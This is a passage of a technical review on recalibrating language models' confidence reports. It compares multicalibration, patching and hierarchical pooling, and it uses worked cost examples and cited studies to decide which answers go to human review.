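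A supplementary experiment in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* starts every method from the same scores but gives MCGrad more detailed inputs than two other grouped methods. MCGrad can search a detailed representation of the difference between two answers, while the other two receive only clusters of similar comparisons. MCGrad had the lowest group error in 11 of 14 cases, and its largest advantage was on length bias. That advantage may come more from the inputs than from the algorithm, because clusters are unlikely to isolate cases where one answer is much longer than the other.

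The same experiment offers a fairer comparison between its two other methods, a logistic regression with a shift for each group and a patching algorithm, because both received identical clusters. Their log loss differed by at most 0.01 on all five datasets. The regression has no shrinkage, so this comparison does not test the hierarchical model, but it is the closest published evidence on language model judges. It suggests that choosing between regression and patching matters little when both use the same groups.

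Fedorova and colleagues used the opposite design. They kept the algorithm and the original scores fixed and changed only the groups, which is also a fair comparison because any difference in results comes from the information in the groups. Groups based on the model's reasoning improved calibration by topic on all four question sets, compared with binning without groups, even though the algorithm was not given the topics. A method can therefore calibrate well on groups it was not given if it has other attributes related to the same errors.

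### Which errors to report

The Brier score alone is not enough because it can hide large errors in a small group, as the running example showed. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) notes that flexible models such as random forests often have lower squared error than a linear model without having smaller errors within subgroups. The two methods in the second row of the table above have almost the same Brier score but quite different errors by subject.

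| Subject | Hierarchical model | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| History | −0.4 points | −1.0 points |
| Medicine | −0.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Mathematics | +2.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Maritime law | +1.3 points | +14.3 points |

A plus sign means overconfidence, which lets wrong answers through unreviewed, and a minus sign means underconfidence, which wastes reviewers' time. A single figure for absolute error would count both as equally bad. Averages can also hide a large error in one subject. Overconfidence, weighted by the number of answers, averages 0.14 points with patching and 0.24 points with the hierarchical model, but patching leaves by far the largest error in any subject.

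The worst-group error is therefore worth reporting, but it is also the least reliable of these measures. If the analyst sets aside 200 of the 1,000 answers for testing, about two of them will be on maritime law. Suppose the true accuracy there is 60%. The hierarchical model's prediction of 61.3% is then much closer than the patched prediction of 74.3%. But there is a 36% chance that both test answers are right, which makes the observed accuracy 100% and the patched prediction look better. The worst-group error should be reported with an uncertainty interval, and a ranking based on it is reliable only if every protected group has enough test answers.

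### Evidence from 2024 on when groups are worth the trouble

The largest comparison of multicalibration with simpler corrections is *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024). They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets: five of tabular data, two of text and two of images. Each dataset had between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, none smaller than 0.5% of the data. They tried many settings for each of two families of multicalibration algorithm, the original method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and one that treats calibration as a game between two learning algorithms. They compared these with simpler corrections, including logistic recalibration and isotonic regression.

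They held the test set fixed, averaged results over three or five splits of the remaining data, and used a validation sample to choose settings. Their main measure was the calibration error of the worst group, computed with a version of ECE that smooths over confidence levels instead of sorting them into bins. The table shows this error for one dataset, from a US medical survey.

| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm | Isotonic regression |
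|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The first three models were already well calibrated overall, and neither multicalibration algorithm reliably improved their worst group. The other three were badly calibrated, and multicalibration helped all of them. Isotonic regression, which ignores groups, achieved most of the improvement for naive Bayes but none for the other two.

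The original algorithm has exactly the same error in every row, and the six corrected models all have the same accuracy, 83.5%. The best setting probably gave all the training data to the multicalibration step and left none for the model. If so, the algorithm replaced the models instead of correcting them, and the best model lost about three points of accuracy.

On text and images, the original algorithm improved the worst group in five of six cases. For a small language model that detects toxic comments, it lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. On product reviews, the original algorithm did better, lowering the error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.078. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying an ordinary correction first because it has almost no settings to tune, whereas searching over multicalibration settings could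 take hours, and many of the settings made no improvement.

These were classifiers trained directly on the outcome they predicted, and the largest had 90 million parameters. Such training tends to produce calibrated probabilities, both within groups and overall. Language models that state their confidence in their own answers are often badly overconfident, so they are more like the naive Bayes model in the table. The results suggest that some correction will help, but they do not show whether the correction has to use groups.

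Later research strengthens the case for using groups, though they don't always help. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon attribute the earlier difficulties partly to repeated rounding, which newer boosting methods avoid, and partly to the training data that the extra step uses up. The second problem hardly applies to a language model that is already trained, because the labelled answers are used only to correct its confidence. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, on Qwen3-8B and on model judges, corrections that used groups did better than single ones. But the two judge corrections that used clusters often failed to beat a single correction on the two smallest datasets. Starting with a single curve is therefore still good advice, especially for an organisation with few labels.

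### Hierarchical scaling followed by binning

Manggala and colleagues combine a hierarchical model with the binning used in distribution-free methods. Their partitions are the cells of the kd-tree described earlier, and their method has five steps.

1. They split the calibration set into two halves.

2. On the first half, they fit the hierarchical logistic regression described earlier, with partitions in place of subjects.

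3. They use this regression to compute a probability for every answer in the second half. These fitted probabilities take the place of the correctness labels.

4. Within each partition, they sort the second half by original confidence, divide it into bins of equal size and average the fitted probabilities in each bin.

5. A new answer gets the average for its partition and bin.

Averaging fitted probabilities instead of labels reduces noise. With 50 answers in a bin and 85% accuracy, the share of correct labels has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The average fitted probability varies much less, but it includes any error in the regression, which the term $\nu$ in the bound described earlier has to account for.

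The published definition of $\nu$ compares the average fitted probability with accuracy at each confidence level over all partitions together, which is too weak for a guarantee within each partition. In the running example, a regression that returned 90% for every answer would have $\nu = 0$, because 90% of all answers are correct, but would be 30 points too high for maritime law. For the guarantee to hold in every subject, $\nu$ has to be the largest misfit in any subject. Estimating that misfit for maritime law would require the additional labels that pooling was supposed to make unnecessary.

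The next table gives the calibration error within partitions on MMLU. Manggala and colleagues asked Mistral and Gemma to express their confidence as either a number or a phrase.

| Correction | Mistral, number | Gemma, number | Mistral, phrase | Gemma, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.636 | 0.532 | 0.603 |
| Single logistic curve | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| Binning, no partitions | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.392 | 0.385 |
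| Binning within partitions | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| Pooled regression, then binning within partitions | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.181 |
| Hierarchical regression, then binning within partitions | 0.149 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 0.182 |

The comparison with the second and third rows is unfair because those corrections don't use the partitions in which the experiment measures error. Among the three methods that do use them, fitting a regression before binning lowers the error by 1 to 5 points. Making that regression hierarchical adds little or no improvement.

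The pooled version also raises doubts about why the partitions help. It fits one curve to all answers, so it cannot account for differences in the model's accuracy between partitions. Only the edges of its bins differ between partitions. Yet for Mistral with numbers its error is 0.160, compared with 0.352 for binning without partitions. Most of that improvement must come from something other than those differences in accuracy, perhaps the number of bins, which Manggala and colleagues tuned for their own methods.

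Chance also contributes to these errors. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 1,390 answers. With eight partitions of 3 to 10 bins each, every bin would hold 17 to 58 answers, so even perfectly calibrated probabilities would show an average error of roughly 5 to 10 points.

Manggala and colleagues also measured the accuracy of answers above a confidence cutoff, averaged over cutoffs from 0 to 1. For Mistral with numbers, this score was 0.306 with the hierarchical regression, 0.217 with the pooled one and 0.255 without correction. The error margins of the first two are wide and overlap. The single logistic curve scored only 0.126, although a curve with a positive slope leaves the answers in the same order. The score therefore depends both on how high the probabilities are and on how well they rank the answers.

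Another language model, Llama 3.1, judged whether the answers were correct. Both models tested are old by late 2026 standards, and current models are better calibrated in some subjects, so the large reductions from 0.6 may not carry over. Manggala and colleagues say their approach complements multicalibration, and they leave overlapping groups to future work.

### Shrinking the patches

One can also put partial pooling inside a multicalibration algorithm. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, do this for insurance premiums, where the prediction is a customer's expected number of claims. For each premium level $k$ and group $\ell$, they estimate the average error in that group, $\hat b_{k\ell}$, and the average error at that premium level over all groups, $\hat b_k$. The patch is a weighted average of the two,

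$$\tilde b_{k\ell} = z\,\hat b_{k\ell} + (1-z)\,\hat b_k, \qquad z = \frac{w}{w + c},$$

where $w$ is the amount of data in the group at that level and $c$ controls the pooling. This is the same weighting as in the Beta model for the running example, with $c$ in place of $\nu$. Denuit and colleagues treat $c$ as a setting to tune. Raj, in the work on human raters described earlier, instead estimates the equivalent weight from how much the raters differ, as a hierarchical model does.

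Repeating the algorithm's patches gradually undoes the shrinkage. Suppose $c = 20$ and all answers in the running example stay in one wide confidence bin. The first patch moves maritime law from 90% to 80%, a third of the way to its observed accuracy of 60%. The second moves it to about 73% and the third to about 69%. If the process continues, it converges to 60%, as it would without shrinkage. To keep the effect of pooling, an analyst has to stop after one round or use a validation sample to decide when to stop.

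Denuit and colleagues tested the method on 677,991 French motor insurance policies, grouped by vehicle age. The table shows the test-set deviance, a measure of prediction error for counts.

| Correction | Iterative | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36,311 | 36,311 |
| Without groups | 33,883 | 33,912 |
| With groups | 33,780 | 33,809 |

The correction without groups achieved 96% of the largest improvement. The iterative method with shrinkage outperformed isotonic regression fitted separately in each group by 29 units. But its lead was the same when neither method used groups, so the experiment gives no evidence that shrinkage helped. All three groups were large, so there was little for shrinkage to correct. A test on subjects as small as maritime law would be more informative.

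*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches in another way. It still checks predictions by group, but instead of comparing averages, it uses a Bayesian check of whether the prediction is plausible given the group's data. It applies this check to every possible subgroup in the dataset rather than to a fixed list.

### Patching a hierarchical model

The reverse combination fits a hierarchical model first, then corrects the errors that remain in listed groups. No published study seems to have tested this on language model confidence, so the following is a proposal.

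1. The analyst fits the hierarchical model on one part of the labelled data.

2. On a second part, the analyst computes the difference between prediction and accuracy, with an interval, for every listed group and confidence band.

3. Where a group has enough answers and the error is clearly larger than chance would produce, the analyst shifts all the predictions in that group and band by the estimated error. The analyst then checks the other groups again.

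4. A third part of the data decides whether the patched version replaces the original, for instance by the betting rule of Dey and colleagues.

Suppose the hierarchical model in the running example uses only the subject of each answer. It predicts 94.6% for history, 85.0% for medicine and 73.7% for maritime law. If the second part of the data shows the same pattern as the first, citation answers have an average prediction of 89.0% but an accuracy of 74.3%, a gap of about five standard errors. Lowering their predictions by 14.7 points gives 79.9% for history, 70.2% for medicine and 58.9% for maritime law, close to the observed 80%, 70% and 60%. This shift keeps the differences between subjects that the hierarchical model has already learned. Plain patching started from 90% for every answer, so it gave citation answers in all three subjects 74.3%.

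The same shift lowers the average prediction for history as a whole by 2.5 points, so history needs another check, as in plain patching. Each round also reuses the second part of the data, so later patches are more likely to correct errors due to chance.

The check in step 2 covers only listed groups. Dey and colleagues have a test that can be used to look beyond those groups for errors related to any measured feature of the answers. They give the example of a model that is right 80% of the time at 80% confidence, where every wrong answer confuses minutes with hours. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a test that compares errors between similar answers could find the pattern if the chosen features capture it.

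In maritime law, neither check can reliably detect an error of the size that pooling can cause, because the subject has only ten answers. The patched model would keep the result of the pooling and the citation shift, and the analyst would have no evidence from maritime law itself that this result was right.

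## Using recalibrated confidence to decide what humans review

The escalation threshold depends on two costs, that of reviewing an answer and that of releasing a wrong one. Suppose a review costs 1 and a released error costs 5, in any unit, and reviewers find and correct every error. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, releasing it costs $5(1-p)$ on average and reviewing it costs 1. The two are equal at $p = 0.8$, so the overseer should release answers at 0.8 or above and review the rest. With a review cost of $c_r$ and an error cost of $c_e$, the threshold is

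$$\tau = 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the cheapest threshold when confidence is calibrated. They also show that a constant bias in the confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. If a model always overstates its chance of being correct by 10 points, an overseer who sets the threshold at 80% is really accepting answers with a true chance of 70% or more. The shift costs money only if some answers have a true chance between 70% and 80%, so corrections matter most for answers near the threshold.

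### What the corrections save in the running example

| Confidence used | Reviews | Released errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Hierarchical model, subject only | 100 | 75 | 475 |
| Patching, subject and citation | 300 | 25 | 425 |
| Hierarchical model, subject and citation | 200 | 45 | 425 |

The original reports are all 90%, so every answer goes out without review and the 100 errors cost 500. The hierarchical correction by subject lowers confidence to 78% in mathematics and 77% in maritime law. Reviewing the 100 answers in those two subjects costs 100 and catches 25 errors, which saves 125. Patching also sends the 210 citation answers to review, because it lowers their confidence to 74.3%.

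A hierarchical model that includes a citation effect also gives a total cost of 425. It estimates that about 83% of history citations are correct, so the overseer releases them, whereas with the patched estimates the overseer reviews them. Exactly 80% are in fact correct, so either choice costs 100. All the model's other estimates fall on the same side of 0.8 as the patched ones, so the other decisions are the same. The reduction from 475 to 425 therefore comes from including the citation attribute, not from the choice of framework. Even an overseer who knew the exact accuracy of all six kinds of answer could not get the total below 425.

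These totals come from the same answers used to learn the corrections, so costs on new answers would probably be somewhat higher. The totals also depend on the assumed cost of an error.

| Cost of a released error | Threshold | Original reports | By subject | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 80% | 500 | 475 | 425 |
| 10 | 90% | 1,000 | 700 | 550 |

When an error costs 3, every estimate is above the threshold, so neither correction changes any decision. An organisation that is unsure of its costs can make this table for its own answers before paying for a more elaborate method.

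### What calibration guarantees about a decision

Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, explain that if reports are calibrated, no rule based on the reports alone has a lower expected cost than acting as if they were correct. The original reports in the running example are calibrated. An overseer who believes them correctly expects 100 errors at a cost of 500. The only other rule that treats equal reports equally is to review everything, which costs 1,000.

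So calibration makes the estimate of expected loss accurate, but doesn't necessarily make the loss low. Noarov and colleagues add that calibration can fail once the decision maker knows something more about the case. The overseer here does, because they know which subject area the case belongs to.

Multicalibration extends the guarantee to every listed group, on average over the group's answers. This is why Detommaso and colleagues write that users can treat such scores "as if they were true probabilities". A short calculation shows what the remaining calibration error can cost. Suppose answers with report $q \ge \tau$ have a true accuracy $a < \tau$. Releasing one of them instead of reviewing it costs an extra

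$$c_e(1-a) - c_r = c_e(\tau - a) \le c_e(q - a).$$

The same bound holds for needless reviews, so the average extra cost per answer in a group is at most $c_e$ times the group's average calibration error. With the tolerance used earlier for patching, the calibration error in history is at most 2.9 points, and the extra cost is at most 0.15 per answer. In maritime law the limits are 22.4 points and 1.12 per answer, which is more than a review costs. The guarantee therefore gives an overseer good reason to trust the confidence reports in history, but it doesn't justify releasing any maritime law answer without review.

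An overseer with one fixed threshold needs less than full multicalibration. Noarov and colleagues show that it is enough for predictions to be right on average among the cases where the decision maker takes each action. In a review scheme, this condition holds if each group's average reported confidence matches its share of correct answers, separately for released and reviewed answers. Checking these two averages per group takes far fewer labels than checking ten confidence levels.

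It is easy to overlook whether average confidence matches accuracy among the reviewed answers. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) contrasts conditions of this kind with decision calibration, a weaker condition that compares predicted and actual losses only for the chosen action. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on medical answers and is right on 95% of them. All of them go to review, and each costs 1, as predicted, so decision calibration holds even though releasing them would have cost only 0.25 each.

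*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that suits this use, called Cutoff Calibration Error. It assesses calibration over intervals of reported probability, such as everything above 80%. It is testable, unlike ECE, which the paper shows cannot be estimated from data in many practical cases. It also comes with guarantees for yes-or-no decisions.

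### Approving or withholding a whole subject

Some organisations want to decide whether all of a subject's answers can go out unreviewed, rather than decide answer by answer. The posterior distribution from a hierarchical model suits this decision because it gives the probability that the subject's accuracy is below the required level. The table uses the Beta model from the running example, with a prior that is centred on 85% and carries as much weight as 20 answers.

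| Subject | Posterior mean | Chance that accuracy is below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| History | 94.7% | under 0.1% |
| Medicine | 85.0% | 1% |
| Mathematics | 78.2% | 67% |
| Maritime law | 76.7% | 64% |

An organisation that accepts a 5% risk of wrongly approving a subject would approve history and medicine but not the other two. Using the posterior means would lead to the same decisions here.

If a released error cost 4, the threshold would fall to 75% and the rules would disagree about maritime law. Its posterior mean accuracy is 76.7%, so a rule based on the mean releases its answers. But there is a 39% chance that its true accuracy is below 75%, and the lower bound that it exceeds with 95% probability is 63%. A rule based on either of these figures withholds them.

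For a single answer, the mean is the right number to use. The expected cost of release is $4 \times 0.233 = 0.93$, slightly below the review cost of 1, and uncertainty about the accuracy doesn't change that. Approving a subject is a larger commitment, because one wrong estimate affects every later answer. Over 1,000 maritime-law answers, release costs 933 on average, against 1,000 for review, but there is a 5% chance that release costs about 1,470 or more. Delaying approval to review the first hundred answers costs only about 7 more on average than releasing them, and it gives the organisation 110 labelled answers instead of ten.

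The 39% depends heavily on the prior. With a flat prior, which borrows nothing from other subjects, the same six right answers out of ten give an 89% chance that accuracy is below 75%. An analyst should compute both figures, and when they differ this much, the subject needs more labels. Multicalibration does not give a comparable figure. Its patched report of 74.3%, with an allowed error of 22 points, is compatible with any accuracy from 52% to 97%.

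Approving whole subjects also misses error-prone groups of answers within a subject, which patching can catch. Medicine passes easily, yet only 70% of its citation answers are correct, so approving the whole subject would release 30 wrong ones. The organisation could use the posterior to decide which subjects are eligible for release and still apply the threshold to each answer within them.

### Calibrated reports that leave review unfocused

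*OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) begins with two models that make the same diagnoses and are wrong equally often. One reports high confidence in its mistakes. The other reports lower confidence when it is wrong, so only its confidence reports help people choose which cases to re-examine.

After patching, the running example is closer to the first model than its low calibration error suggests. Reviewers read 300 answers to find 75 errors, and they can't tell which of the 90 mathematics answers to read first. Suppose a better signal split those 90 into two halves, with 43 of 45 answers right in the first and 26 of 45 in the second. Reporting 96% for the first half and 58% for the second would be as well calibrated as reporting the 76.7% average for all 90. But the overseer could then review only the second half, which would lower the cost from 90 to 55, with 45 for the reviews and 10 for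 the two errors released. If confidence separated right from wrong answers perfectly in every subject, the total cost would fall from 425 to 100.

New information, such as the groups based on the model's reasoning that Fedorova and colleagues tested, can produce this improvement, but recalibrating with a single rising curve cannot. The gain will also be uneven, because some models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better in one subject than in another.

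A stricter threshold doesn't always make the released answers more accurate, either. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the threshold always improves accuracy only if there are no "inversion zones", bands of confidence where accuracy is higher than it is for all answers above the band. Suppose a model gets 184 of 200 answers right when its confidence is 80–90%, but only 85 of 100 when its confidence is higher. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% then lowers the accuracy of released answers from about 90% to 85%.

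Calibrated confidence has no zones where accuracy falls as reported confidence rises. Calibration over all subjects together can still leave such zones within one subject, so the analyst should check each subject separately, using answers that were not used for the correction. Doku studied recommendation systems and clinical triage, not language models' confidence in their answers. In that work, when film-rating data changed over time, confidence based on the number of past ratings produced as many reversals as withholding predictions at random.

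### Leaving the decision to the model

An organisation could skip the threshold and tell the model to escalate when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this in April 2026 with eight models from four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth set, of ethical dilemmas, served as a robustness check.

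Most scenarios included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Varying the accuracy in the hint showed how often each model escalated at each level. A model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time, was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. For two models, the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at 100% accuracy.

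The experiment then removed the hint. If a model now escalated as often as it had with a hint of 80%, its self-estimated accuracy was taken to be 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But the gaps in individual conditions ranged from −38 points in loan approval to +27 points in comment moderation, so large errors in opposite directions cancelled in the average. GPT-5-mini ran on only three of the five datasets because of content filters. Because the self-estimates are inferred from behaviour, they include any noise in the escalation curves, some of which did not fall steadily as the hinted accuracy rose.

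Instructions helped some models. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should escalate when its chance of being correct is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower expected loss in 64.7% of cases by default, and in 87.1% when the prompt included the ratio and the model used more reasoning. After fine-tuning to read the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected loss, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice in nearly 100% of cases, even on a dataset it had not trained on.

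When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju took the hint away from the fine-tuned model, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used that number correctly in its arithmetic. At the 4-to-1 cost ratio, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The threshold rule takes one line of code, but it needs a trustworthy probability, which is difficult to get. This favours applying the threshold outside the model, to recalibrated confidence, where the overseer can see and change it.

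### Too few reviewers

If reviewers have time for only 150 of the 300 answers that patching flags, they should read the ones most likely to be wrong. The order of the answers then matters more than the threshold. The table shows how many of the 100 errors reviewers would find on average, with ties broken at random.

| Ranking used | Errors found in 150 reviews |
|---|---|
| Original reports | 15 |
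| Hierarchical model, subject only | 32.5 |
| Patching, subject and citation | 38.6 |
| Hierarchical model, subject and citation | 43.3 |

The last two methods cost the same when reviewers had time for everything. With limited review time they differ, because patching gives all 210 citation answers the same 74.3% and reviewers cannot tell which to check first. The hierarchical model puts maritime law and medical citations first. Patching with the smaller tolerance of 0.0002 would also find 43.3 errors, since it separates history citations from the others. An organisation short of reviewers therefore has reason to make finer distinctions than the threshold alone requires, if it has enough labels to support them.

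### Reviewers who make mistakes

The calculations so far assume perfect reviewers. Suppose instead that a reviewer catches a share $s$ of the wrong answers and never spoils a right one. Review is then worth its cost only below

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{c_r}{s\,c_e}.$$

With $s = 0.9$, the threshold falls from 80% to 77.8%. Patching sends the same 300 answers to review, and the total cost rises from 425 to 462.5.

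Reviewers who redo the work from scratch can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If they end up with a correct answer with probability $h$, whatever the model answered, the threshold becomes

$$\tau = h - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

With $h = 0.9$, the review threshold is only 70%. All the patched reports are above that, so the rule releases every answer without review, at a total cost of 500. Reviewing the 300 answers would raise the total to 575. The model is right on 75% of them, so reviewers would have to be right on more than 95% for review to lower the total cost.

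Telling reviewers that a model was unsure can affect their work. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied 259 clinicians who treated simulated patients based on real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI model's predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the software withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you". The results below cover only those wrong or withheld predictions.

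| | Alone | Wrong prediction shown | Told that the model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral reversed the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Tang and Chen cite the study as evidence that deferral moves errors around without removing them, a somewhat stronger claim than the results support. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those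 who had, but this comparison was exploratory.

Unlike in a typical review scheme, clinicians could still see the model's other predictions for the same patient, and they worked through an online survey. They also always did the unaided cases first, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the difference. Even so, an overseer should not assume that reviewers do as well on escalated answers as they do alone. Showing clinicians the model's wrong answer was worse than withholding it. Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the model's might avoid both problems, but the study did not test that.

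### Testing the model and its reviewers together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate the whole arrangement instead of the model alone. If a threshold releases a share $c$ of the answers, a share $a$ of those are correct, and reviewers get a share $h$ of the rest right, the reliability of the combined system is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h.$$

For the patched running example, this is $0.675 + 0.3h$. Perfect reviewers bring it to 97.5%, and reviewers who are right 90% of the time bring it to 94.5%. With reviewers who are right 75% of the time, it is 90%, the same as with no review.

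The study that introduced the READY framework applied it to 16 AI systems that audited 750 patient records, answering questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a stated confidence. READY used half the cases to set a confidence threshold intended to achieve reliability 5 points above the required level, then tested that threshold unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% bound on its reliability reached the required level.

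GLM-5.2 failed because of that last condition. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the 76% target, but its lower bound was 72.5%. Maritime law similarly passed on its mean and failed on its lower bound. The published bounds treat the share of cases sent to review as fixed, although under the paper's own method, they should also account for uncertainty in that share.

Better discrimination can also reduce the need for human review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but their AUROCs were 0.601 and 0.681. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Part of such a difference in review rates can come from coarse confidence reports, which leave few thresholds to choose from. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC of all 16 systems, 0.711, but needed review of 61.9% of cases because its next usable threshold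 was far stricter than the target required.

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. Lowering that figure to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review, across all systems and targets, from 53% to 76%. The break-even value, the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system would still qualify, was 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and at least 66% for every system. The clinicians in the respiratory study were right 62% of the time on their own. Their task was different, and its cases were selected because the model had erred, but the result shows that 90% is not a safe default for the hard cases that escalation selects.

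READY does not recalibrate the confidence reports. If a threshold is chosen from labelled results, the reports only have to rank the answers usefully, whereas a threshold derived from costs requires true probabilities. But one threshold for several subjects works well only if the same confidence means about the same accuracy in each subject, so an organisation with several protected groups should apply the test to each group.

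The team running the review should also measure how often its reviewers are right. In addition to auditing a random sample of released answers, it can have a second expert check a random sample of reviewed answers without seeing the first reviewer's decision. If reviewers are right about 90% of the time, about 140 of these checks are enough to estimate their success rate to within 5 percentage points.

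## Checking that the calibration still holds in use

A learned correction relies on the assumption that answers reported at 90% confidence are correct as often in use as they were in the calibration set. Five kinds of change can make this assumption false.

| What changes | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of questions | Errors that used to cancel no longer do | Group shares move while accuracy within each group stays the same |
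| The subject | The calibration set has no answers on it | More questions fall outside every listed group |
| The model version | The same report goes with a different accuracy | Reports or accuracy change on a fixed set of test questions |
| The prompt | The same answer gets a different report | Reports on the test questions change, though the answers may not |
| The consequences of a report | High reports start to cover weaker answers | More reports exceed the escalation threshold, and accuracy there falls |

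### A new mix of questions

Let $w(x)$ be how many times more common a question $x$ is now than in the calibration set. The average error of the corrected probability $q$ in the new mix is then $E[w(x)(q-Y)]$, computed over the old one. If $w$ is a weighted sum of the listed groups, $w = \sum_g c_g\, g$, this becomes

$$\sum_g c_g\, E\bigl[g\,(q-Y)\bigr].$$

Multiaccuracy keeps every term small, so the average stays right even if nobody knew about the new mix when fitting the correction. *HappyMap* (2023) credits this result to Kim and colleagues, who call it universal adaptability. *Multi-CATE* (2024) aims for a small error on any new mix within a broad class. *Multicalibration Boosting* extends the argument to multicalibration. All of this assumes covariate shift, which means the questions change but the chance of a right answer to any given question does not.

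In the running example, swapping the volumes of history and medicine left the original reports 3 points too high on average. The weight here is 0.5 for history, 2 for medicine and 1 for the other subjects. After the same swap, the patched reports are only 0.3 points too low on average. A hierarchical model with a good correction for each subject gives the same protection.

The protection weakens when a rare group becomes more common, because each group adds its error multiplied by its share of questions to the average. After patching, the model was still 14 points overconfident on maritime law. This adds 0.14 points to the average error when maritime law makes up 1% of questions, but would add about 4 points at 30%. Neither framework helps if the mix of questions changes along an attribute that nobody listed, such as a shift within medicine from familiar drugs to new ones.

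Fedorova and colleagues' tests of transfer between question sets show how harmful a larger change can be. The table gives Brier scores for three of the 12 combinations.

| Learned on, used on | No correction | Single correction | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| PopQA, MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
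| MMLU, PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |

A correction learned on the similar MMLU-Pro set worked nearly as well on MMLU as one learned on MMLU itself, which scored 0.112 with both topic and reasoning groups. But the single correction did worse than no correction in five of the 12 transfers, the correction by topic did so in three, and corrections using reasoning groups, alone or alongside topics, did so only once. Every failure involved PopQA, where the model answers 21% of questions correctly, compared with 83% on MMLU. A correction learned on such hard questions lowers confidence far too much on easy ones.

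### A subject with no labelled answers

Suppose users start asking about aviation law, which the calibration set does not cover. With the earlier prior, the hierarchical model predicts 85% accuracy, with an interval of 67% to 97%. It would predict the same for any other new subject whose answers came with the same confidence reports, because it uses nothing else about the questions.

Multi-domain temperature scaling, an earlier method, does use the content of new cases. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate temperature for each known domain, then trained a linear regression to predict the temperature from the classifier's embedding of each input. A new input therefore gets its own temperature without needing a domain label. In tests on image classifiers, one network had an average ECE of 5.3% on microscope images from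 14 unseen experiments, compared with 13.8% for a single temperature. On photographs with familiar kinds of damage at new levels of severity, the average was 4.6%, compared with 5.7%. The method did slightly worse than a single temperature on a minority of unseen domains.

Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a new domain. The bound is small if the correction works on the old domains, the new inputs resemble some mixture of the old ones, and a single correction can suit both the old and new domains. An analyst can check the resemblance without labels, but not whether the same correction suits both. For example, questions about aviation law may resemble a mixture of maritime law and engineering questions, but the model may still have a different error rate on them.

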